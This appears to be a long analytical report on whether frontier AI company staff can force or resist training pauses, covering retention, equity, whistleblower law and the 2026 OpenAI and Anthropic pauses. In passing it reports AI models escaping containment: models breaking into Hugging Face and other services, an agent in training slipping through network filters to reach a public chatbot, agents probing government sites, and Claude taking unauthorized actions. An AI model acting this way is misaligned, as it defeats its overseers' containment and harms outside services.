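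The case shows that staff can defeat a board that dismisses their chief executive, even if the directors acted within their authority, as WilmerHale found they did here. A board that ordered a halt to training would have the same kind of authority and would depend on the same kind of people to carry out the order.

The staff did not win Altman's return alone. Investors were also pressing for it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Their pressure seems not to have been enough by itself, because the board defied them on Sunday by appointing Shear and gave in only after the letter. But Microsoft made its offer in between, and the letter would have been much weaker without it. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", but the offer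 had the opposite effect.

### Two threats in 2026

Staff at one of today's frontier AI companies could threaten to quit unless it paused pretraining for six months or, if it had announced such a pause, unless it resumed. The conditions of 2023 would favour the staff who wanted to resume over those who wanted to pause, though less than they favoured Altman's supporters.

| What helped staff in 2023 | Staff demanding a pause | Staff resisting a pause |
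|---|---|---|
| A destination with computing power | Mostly missing | Present unless rivals pause too |
| A large public count | Possible, but far short of 2023 | Untested |
| Speed | Weak without a deadline | Strong only if the pause is long |
| A financial reason to want to win | Reversed | Present |
| A chief executive and investors as allies | Some executives in principle, few investors | Investors perhaps, the chief executive usually not |

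No frontier AI company has stopped development for long, so employees who want a pause can't move to one that has. They could leave the industry, as Coxon did, and their employer would still lose their labour. But they would give up far more than OpenAI's staff expected to lose by moving to Microsoft, so managers would have more reason to doubt a threat to leave.

The July 2026 letter showed that organisers can still collect a thousand names quickly, but only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed it, even though their chief executive supported it. About 5,100 of them would have to sign to match the 97% at OpenAI in 2023. A threat to stop one training run would need far fewer people, if they were the ones who run it. They would also have to agree on how long a pause should last and what should end it, whereas everyone at OpenAI could tell whether Altman was back. Managers could respond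 to a demand for a pause by promising a review, and the demand would lose urgency unless a training run was about to start or an incident had just happened.

Staff resisting a pause could threaten to join rivals that have chips, and stopping the pause would protect the value of their shares. But those rivals would be a worse destination than Microsoft was in 2023. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, while a rival in 2026 would have none of the old employer's code and would probably want a few hundred researchers rather than the whole company. A short pause might also end before anyone had organised against it.

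A bigger problem for Anthropic employees who opposed Dario Amodei over the pretraining delay would be that they had no dismissed leader to follow, as OpenAI's staff had in Sam Altman. Amodei announced the delay himself. He and his co-founders also control most of the general shareholder vote, so employees could not easily frighten the board into overruling him.

A board that imposed a pause on an unwilling chief executive would face a situation much closer to November 2023. This could plausibly happen at OpenAI, where a committee of directors has the final say on safety. The stock market listing expected in 2027 could give staff a financial reason to resist, as the endangered share sale did in 2023. The directors would at least have a reason they could publish, such as a failed safety test, and some researchers might agree with it. Their position would be stronger still if the main rivals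 had also agreed to pause, because staff could not then threaten to continue the same work at one of them.

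## Whether a company that pauses keeps its researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training twice in 2026. These pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether researchers stay at a company that slows down, but all were fairly short, and most research continued.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July hacks, in which its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning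 run for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

OpenAI's staff still had plenty to do during the halt. They attacked their own research systems to find weaknesses, extended the monitoring of models in training, and reviewed the halted jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart. They moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked.

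OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, the company told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on that date, and this was probably the same run. If so, the researchers assigned to OpenAI's most ambitious project waited some weeks for it to resume. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

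OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On September 20 an agent in training, meant to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. (Reuters dated this to September 2, but accounts based on OpenAI's report give the later date.) On September 25 OpenAI announced that it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The wording doesn't make clear whether pretraining also stopped. The Chinese news site Qianlong (2026) reported that ChatGPT kept running. OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more alignment training.

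OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 after a six-day pause, having barred frontier training from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. During the pause, researchers also could not use their best models as agents, which they had come to rely on heavily. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quoted the company as saying that it would probably have to "hit pause" again.

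### Anthropic's pauses and the staff it moved

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower than some headlines implied. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused only the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises) for its unreleased models. The pause lasted several weeks, while staff built a program to detect dangerous behaviour in those environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September, but some environments still awaited human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that the company had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests.

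The delay to pretraining, announced on November 30, was the longest halt either company had disclosed. It was due to last at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Rojas. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

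Anthropic had been moving people to safety and security work for months before its November announcement. Nolan reported in September that about 150 product engineers had started moving to security in April. Dozens more technical staff followed over the autumn, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, with no date for their return. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that in November the company added more than 100 people from the teams that build its models, including several senior leaders.

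A hundred people is only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but it must be a considerably larger share of its capability researchers. These moves slow capability work roughly as resignations would, except that no rival gains anyone. They also carry a risk, because a pretraining specialist who finds herself doing security work indefinitely may decide that this isn't the job she took, possibly long after pretraining has resumed.

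### Whether anyone left

OpenAI did not mention any departures in its August and September accounts of the first pause, and neither Rojas nor Ortutay reported any when they covered Anthropic's delay. This is very weak evidence that nobody left. A company has no reason to disclose that staff are leaving over a pause, and a reporter writing within days after a delay is announced could hardly know.

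Some online commenters connected OpenAI's August pause with the recent departures of several of its managers, according to Yicai. They suspected that companies might start to cite safety when a training run was going badly. Yicai offered no evidence for this, and pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a pause for safety from one caused by a failing run.

Two capability researchers are known to have left Anthropic around the time of its summer pause, Shaya Zarkesh in late August and Jacob Coxon in early September. Both thought the company was moving too fast. Pauses may also drive out researchers who get bored and join faster companies, but they have little reason to say so publicly, whereas people who want longer pauses write public letters.

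Researchers also leave companies that haven't paused. Jeff Dean left Google in August and took several senior researchers with him, when Google had not announced a pause. The number of people who left OpenAI or Anthropic during a pause would mean little unless compared with the number who leave in ordinary months.

### Why a short pause says little about a long one

A researcher who wants to leave has to find another job, negotiate an offer and often wait for her next shares to vest. If shares vest every three months, the average wait is about six weeks, three times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. Someone who decided to leave on the first day of the pause might well have changed her mind before she could hand in her notice.

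Moving to a rival also has a cost that doesn't depend on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a researcher would give up $50,000 a month in pay to do frontier work at a rival instead of whatever her employer can offer during a pause, and that moving would cost her $300,000 in lost shares, disruption and lost time. She gains by moving only if she expects the pause to last more than six months (300,000 / 50,000). She and nearly everyone like her would stay through a six-week delay, but many of them would leave during a year-long pause. Companies could therefore have lost almost no researchers in every pause so far and still lose a great many in a long one.

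The pauses of 2026 also changed most people's work very little. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models, so many researchers presumably moved to other projects too. Pretraining continued during Anthropic's summer pause, as far as anyone has disclosed, and reinforcement learning continued during its pretraining delay.

The summer pauses also overlapped. A reinforcement learning researcher frustrated at OpenAI in early August would have found Anthropic holding back some of the same kind of work. She could still have gone to Google, Meta or xAI, but the two companies most likely to attract her were both slowing down, though not by agreement. Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of whether a company that slows down alone keeps its researchers, because OpenAI had resumed training almost two months earlier.

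Even that delay may have set researchers back less than it seems. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader thought a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Nobody outside the company can settle this. If the delay fell in a natural gap, the pretraining team lost little, and even if they all stayed, that would not show that researchers will stay through a pause that interrupts their work.

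The effect of a short pause is also hard to measure because so few researchers leave in that time. A company with 1,000 capability researchers that normally loses 15 a month would expect to lose seven or eight in any two weeks, and chance alone could easily produce anything from three to 13. If a two-week pause increased departures by half, the company could not tell from its own figures.

### How readily researchers change employers

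The invented company in the earlier example normally lost 1.5% of its researchers a month. Some published data suggest that this is about right. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) the share of each company's hires who were still there two years later. The last column of the table converts these estimates into an average monthly loss, calculated as 1 − s^(1/24), where s is the share who stayed.

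| Company | Still there after two years | Implied monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 1.7% |
| Meta | 64% | 1.8% |

These estimates come from an investor, predate the pauses by more than a year, and don't separate capability researchers from other staff. The same firm estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was about eleven to one. Part of that gap may exist because OpenAI and DeepMind had more people to lose.

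Anthropic was then the company with the most cautious reputation and the best staff retention. This fits Amodei's claim that responsible practices attract people. But Anthropic was also growing extremely fast, and its shares were rising in value, which would have kept people there whatever they thought about safety. It had not yet paused anything, so the figures show at most that researchers like working for a company that is both careful and at the frontier. They can't show whether researchers would stay if it had to choose between the two.

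In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit AI researchers with very large pay offers. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's technology chief called an exaggeration. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. Meta hired several people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who became its chief scientist. OpenAI responded by giving about 1,000 research and engineering staff special awards, paid over two years.

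Amodei refused to match such offers one by one because he thought it would be unfair to colleagues of similar ability. He said that many of his employees had turned Meta down and that some wouldn't even talk to it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic did lose fewer well-known researchers to Meta than OpenAI did. If his employees stayed for the mission, as he suggests, they might also stay through a pause that served it.

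AI researchers can change employers quickly. Mira Murati founded the start-up Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former OpenAI colleagues. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, reportedly turned down a very large offer from Meta that summer, then joined Meta in October. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines and returned to OpenAI. At least two of the people Meta had hired from OpenAI went back to OpenAI within about a month.

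The loss of a researcher isn't always permanent. A company that paused for a year and then resumed with plenty of chips and money could probably win some people back, and they would bring knowledge from the rivals they had joined. But the company couldn't rely on getting them back, because those rivals would also be trying to keep them.

### Shares and the stock market listing

Unvested equity can be a strong reason to stay, at least for executives. In *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) studied US companies that let their chief executives' stock options vest early to avoid an accounting charge. The voluntary departure rate of those chief executives roughly tripled.

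A lock-up does much less to keep people, because an employee who resigns still owns the shares she can't yet sell. At most, it makes her wait for the cash that would let her retire, start a company or take a lower-paid job at a nonprofit.

Evidence from other companies suggests that going public makes employees more likely to leave. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared US technology companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew, often because the stock market happened to fall after they filed. The companies that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents. These companies also hired new inventors, so they didn't run short of people.

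It will be harder to tell what Anthropic's delay shows about keeping researchers, because the delay began in the same month as the company's listing and the next release of locked-up shares, from December 15, falls in the middle of it. If many researchers leave Anthropic in January, some will be leaving because they can sell their shares and finally afford to go.

The share price also affects whether researchers stay. In August, before the listing, Heath (2026) wrote in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that it was hard not to imagine the market reacting strongly if a listed company had done what OpenAI had just done. When Anthropic announced the delay to pretraining, its shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, Ortutay reported. An employee with 2,500 unvested shares gained about $36,000 on paper that day. To buy out those shares, a rival would have had to offer her about $266,000, compared with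 $207,500 at the listing price.

This is weak evidence that investors reward pauses. Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were circulating that weekend, and some investors may have bought because of them. Others may have decided that a better reputation was worth a six-week delay. Investors would see a year without pretraining differently. If it halved the share price, that employee's unvested shares would be worth about $133,000, and a rival could replace them for half as much just when she was most tempted to leave.

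Rivals can also make moving less risky for new recruits. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its rule that new staff work for six months before any of their shares vest. A researcher who moves there starts earning shares at once, whereas at Anthropic she would wait six months. Until OpenAI goes public, its staff still depend on it to arrange share sales, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

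### What would make people stay

The researcher would leave if she expected a pause to last more than six months. The table varies one condition at a time to show what might change her mind.

| Change | She leaves if she expects the pause to last more than |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Her employer finds her more interesting work, which halves the gap to $25,000 a month | 12 months |
| Her employer pays $150,000 to everyone who stays to the end | 9 months |
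| A rival offers her a $150,000 signing bonus | 3 months |
| Rivals pause the same work for as long | She stays |

The last row holds only if every company she would consider joining also pauses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused, she could still join Meta, xAI or any start-up with enough chips. A promise by rivals not to hire from a paused company would have a similar effect to all of them pausing, if competition law allowed it.

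Researchers care a great deal about what they work on, and some accept lower pay for work they like. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that young biologists had received and found that jobs allowing them to do and publish science paid roughly a quarter less. If AI researchers feel the same way about frontier models, a company would have to pay them a lot to do dull work. OpenAI probably lost few people to dull work during its two-week pause, because the pause came with an urgent engineering problem that some of the best people in the company had to solve.

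That would be harder to maintain for a year. Nuclear weapons laboratories faced a similar difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, and tests resumed in 1961. When the Senate debated a partial test ban in 1963, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support conditional on several safeguards, including that the laboratories keep research programmes good enough to attract and retain scientists. The Joint Chiefs evidently thought that a halt could make experts leave even when they had nowhere else to design bombs, whereas AI researchers have several other places to continue their work.

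Anthropic's decision to move senior leaders to safety work along with more junior staff probably helps it keep researchers. People are more likely to see safety work as important, and good for their careers, if the best-known people in the company are doing it. The decision also keeps some teams together, so researchers who are unsure about the new work still have their old colleagues. But if staff come to see safety work as somewhere the company puts people between training runs, the effect could easily reverse.

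**Pay.** Anthropic could afford to pay people large sums to stay. Its personnel expenses in the first half of 2026, divided by the 5,300 people it had in September, work out at about $1.2 million per employee per year. The true average must have been higher, because it had fewer people in the first half of the year. Paying 1,000 researchers an extra $1.2 million each to stay through a year-long pause would cost $1.2 billion, about 1% of what the company expected to retain from its share sales. Capability researchers earn more than the average, so the bill might be several times as large, but it would still be affordable. Meta's offers show that a company able to match what most rivals would pay most researchers still can't match what one determined rival would pay the best 20.

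Whether researchers stay depends on how long they expect the pause to last, which is partly up to the company. Suppose the researcher thinks a pause is equally likely to end after two months or after 16, and the company has promised to decide at the two-month mark whether to continue. She does better to wait for that decision, even though the average length of nine months is longer than her limit of six. Waiting costs her $100,000, plus an even chance of having to pay $300,000 to move afterwards. That makes $250,000 on average, compared with $300,000 if she leaves immediately.

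Anthropic's delay until January gives staff a date to wait for. OpenAI's September pause had a condition instead of a date: the company promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A condition is better for safety, because a company that must restart on a fixed day may do so before it is ready. Publishing a condition and setting a review date would give staff most of the benefit of both. This would work less well with each extension, as staff stopped believing that the next review might end the pause.

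Staff who think a pause is necessary lose less by staying. Capability researchers at OpenAI had direct evidence of the danger in August, because their own models had broken out. Nolan reported that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer pauses as a possible success for the July letter and hoped that next time companies would act before an "absurd loss of control" rather than after it. Someone about to leave for a faster company would be unlikely to write that.

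Staff have to trust their leaders more when a company pauses without an incident. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was proactive, and some researchers may wonder why they should stop work over a problem that hasn't happened. They might be more willing if he showed them the evidence behind the decision, including the parts that the company can't publish. Telling them which safety results would allow work to resume would help even more, because they could then shorten the pause by producing those results. People who think the stated reason is false will be much harder to keep, and a company can't easily hide the real reason from the people who run its training.

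As AI progress speeds up, researchers will probably miss more by sitting out a pause. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Ortutay. At that pace, a six-week delay means missing as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. A researcher who sits out a six-month pause in 2027 could miss more than she would have in a year-long pause not long before, so she may be less patient than these figures assume.

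### What AI researchers say about slowing down

Surveys give a rough idea of how many AI researchers want slower progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one, and 27% the pace at the time.

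Respondents were evenly split over whether to go faster. But most of them didn't work at frontier AI companies, whose staff may be keener on speed than the typical conference author, although the July letter shows that many of those staff are worried. Respondents also answered in late 2023, when AI could do far less, and opinion may have shifted a good deal since.

The question was also about progress in general, not about working for a company that slows down alone. It would be more useful to ask capability researchers what they would do if their employer paused pretraining for six weeks, six months or a year, both if its rivals continued and if they paused too. The survey should also cover where they would go, and whether a bonus, a different project or a firm review date would change their answer. It would have to be anonymous, and an outside group should run it, since few people will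 tell their manager they plan to leave.

Even honest answers would predict departures imperfectly. Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner (2000) pooled many studies of why employees leave and found a correlation of about 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting, which means intentions account for only about 14% of the variation in who leaves. Some people who say they would leave never do, and some who would have said they would stay change their minds when a friend leaves and offers them a job.

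### The data that would settle it

Monthly counts of departures by role, team and destination would be enough to answer most of the question, ideally from six months before a pause until a year after it. Destination is essential because a researcher who retires affects the race differently from one who joins a faster rival. The figures should also include returns, and should separate internal moves from departures. A company that keeps all its staff but permanently moves its best pretraining researchers to other work has still reduced its capacity for pretraining, possibly on purpose.

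A comparison group would help separate the effect of the pause from that of the listing. Suppose 1% of Anthropic's capability researchers left each month before the pause and 2.5% a month after it. Suppose also that monthly departures among product engineers, who hold similar shares but kept their normal work, rose from 1% to 2%. The listing would account for about one percentage point of the rise among researchers, and the pause for the other half point. Figures from OpenAI, which hasn't listed, would provide another check.

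Recruitment records would show whether the delay affected hiring. If more pretraining specialists turned Anthropic down after November and gave the delay as their reason, that would support the pessimistic view even if no employees had left. If more safety researchers applied, the company might have gained enough of them to offset the loss of pretraining specialists.

Outsiders can get some of this from LinkedIn profiles, but people update them late and rarely describe their teams accurately. Anthropic has better data and has already given some outsiders access. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff for their November estimate, and Amodei says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Such outsiders could publish departure rates without naming anyone. The months after January would be the most informative, particularly if Amodei extends the delay while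 OpenAI and Google keep training, because Anthropic's researchers would then have to decide how long to wait.

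## What law and contracts let staff say and do

Anthropic's researchers can join a rival at any time during the pretraining delay, because California voids contracts that would stop them. Colleagues who think the delay is too short can say so publicly, but they usually can't reveal the test results or internal messages that might persuade others.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the promise lasted for life and barred them from even mentioning that it existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Vested shares normally belong to the employee outright, but OpenAI gave its staff unusual profit-sharing units that its company documents allowed it to cancel. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,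 2026) puts the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign at nearly $2 million.

Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. That power could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never used it.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, released most of them from the promise, and removed the clause from its exit paperwork. It later agreed to let former staff take part in its share sales on the same terms as current staff. Shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them.

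OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements, which AI companies commonly use. These agreements forbid revealing private information, whereas a promise not to criticise forbids even criticism based on public facts. A former employee can therefore call OpenAI reckless but may not be able to publish the failed test that convinced her. Critics of Jacob Coxon complained that he revealed nothing private when he resigned from Anthropic, but he might have faced a lawsuit if he had.

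### What California protects

Whistleblower law overrides some confidentiality agreements. California's general whistleblower law forbids any employer to punish an employee for telling the government, or someone at the company who can investigate, about what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, goes further for frontier AI companies. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers above the computing threshold in January 2026. Others have probably crossed it since, as training runs have grown.

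The law lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. They must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text on FindLaw. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but a court could interpret the phrase much more narrowly. A pretraining researcher who worries about the model she is building may well not qualify. AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangers, but contractors do not qualify. Legislators removed them from the bill's protections before passing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

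The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.

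Employees can take such a report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered colleague who has the power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists, the public and outside safety groups.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, much as the signatories of the 2024 letter had asked. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, unless the report accuses one of them. This could matter for a slowdown because a researcher can get a warning to the directors even when her managers would rather not pass it on.

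An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the text on FindLaw, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. She can also ask a judge to intervene before the trial, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff into silence. The state's fine is only $10,000 per violation, so a company would have more to fear from her lawsuit.

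### The federal bill and the rules in Europe

No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley and others, would cover current and former employees and contractors of any company, including companies far behind the frontier. They could report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. A person who won a retaliation case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

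The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced in May 2025, and a year later the legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed no further action. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower amendment would still have to get into the final version.

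The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law, which makes it much easier to protect someone who reports it. The directive also covers contractors, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, which LawAI thinks could discourage whistleblowers around San Francisco, where both spouses often work in AI.

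Google DeepMind's London staff fall under British law instead. It protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, whether or not the danger is illegal.

| Law | Whom it protects | Must the employer have broken a law? | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Yes | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
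| SB 53's danger rule | Employees responsible for serious safety risks | No, but the danger must be catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| US federal bill (not yet law) | Employees and contractors, past and present | No | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and others | Generally yes | The employer, authorities and, under strict conditions, the public |
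| British law | Workers | No | The employer, regulators and, under strict conditions, others |

### Dangers that are legal

Training a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it is not in itself a crime in the United States. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, that the models might escape. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The attack did little economic damage, so even someone who predicted it accurately might have struggled to show a risk of $1 billion in losses.

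Worries about pace are even harder to fit into these laws. An employee who believes that automated research is advancing too fast for anyone to supervise is describing a trend, but SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial danger", and the federal bill uses almost the same phrase. LawAI considers the federal bill's protection of warnings about lawful conduct its most important feature, but a researcher would probably still need to name a particular model or test.

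SB 53 gives staff a less obvious way to report their company. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and any employee can report that under California's general whistleblower law. If OpenAI's managers ignored the company's promise to pause development at the "critical" level, a pretraining researcher could report them without having to prove that lives were at risk.

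But a company can rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The law therefore makes a company's promise to slow down more useful to staff, but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could widen legal protection for staff. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but an employee only needs a reasonable belief that her employer is breaking the law, and that belief is easier to defend when the Attorney General has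 alleged the same thing.

Even a protected report may not slow AI development. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a company hasn't broken a law, and that the state emergency office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change what they are doing.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. In its first statement, the company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential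 company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied that they had gone outside their job mandates. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

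Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

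Wang, who coined the term "pacing" that the July letter adopted, gave a different reason for her dismissal. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it hadn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied leaking a story about Astra's design to The Information. They argued that the leak had harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

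OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo endorsed the recommendations in their letter. But OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment.

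Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its secrets or its former employees' privacy, or because the details are unimpressive. The researchers have described their conduct as favourably as they can. Both sides agree there was a lot of contact with people outside the company, so much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI's rules allowed it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing those rules during the investigation, which would make an honest misunderstanding more likely.

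SB 53 would probably give Korbak little protection if he was fired only for what he told METR, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients. The federal bill would not protect him either. A separate federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law.

The researchers would have a better case if they had also warned their managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that these warnings contributed to the firings. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. That claim would look much weaker if employees who shared similar material with a supplier or a customer had kept their jobs.

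This gap in the law is more serious because Amodei and Altman have both promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators need employees to explain what the records mean, and employees will be cautious if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Until then, companies could do much the same with a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, as the three researchers requested.

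### Refusing work together

US labour law protects employees who act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop.

The machinists were protesting about their own conditions, whereas researchers who refuse to train a model would mainly be trying to protect the public. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a care home. The National Labor Relations Board decided that labour law did not protect the call, because the nurses were worried about the residents and not about their own work. Researchers could argue that an AI catastrophe would kill them too, but this argument would probably fail because the danger comes from the product rather than the workplace.

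Staff would have a stronger legal position if they asked for something that affected their own jobs. A demand to delay pretraining for six months is mostly about the company's product, but a demand that managers not fire anyone who refuses to work on an unmonitored model is about job security. A joint protest over the October dismissals is also about job security.

American employers can generally discipline staff who refuse some of their tasks while drawing their salaries, but the law protects a full walkout over working conditions much more strongly. The proposed pledge for AI researchers would let signers come to work and do only safety projects. That might be the least disruptive option for a company that agreed to it, but it would be the easiest for a hostile company to punish. Employers can hire permanent replacements even for lawful strikers if the dispute is over pay or conditions.

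Labour law also excludes supervisors and many managers. The ten star researchers whose resignations might worry Google probably run teams, so they may have the least legal protection despite having the most bargaining power. They may need that protection less, since firing them would harm the company as much as their resignations would.

In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The company said they had disrupted the workplace, and some of them complained to the labour board.

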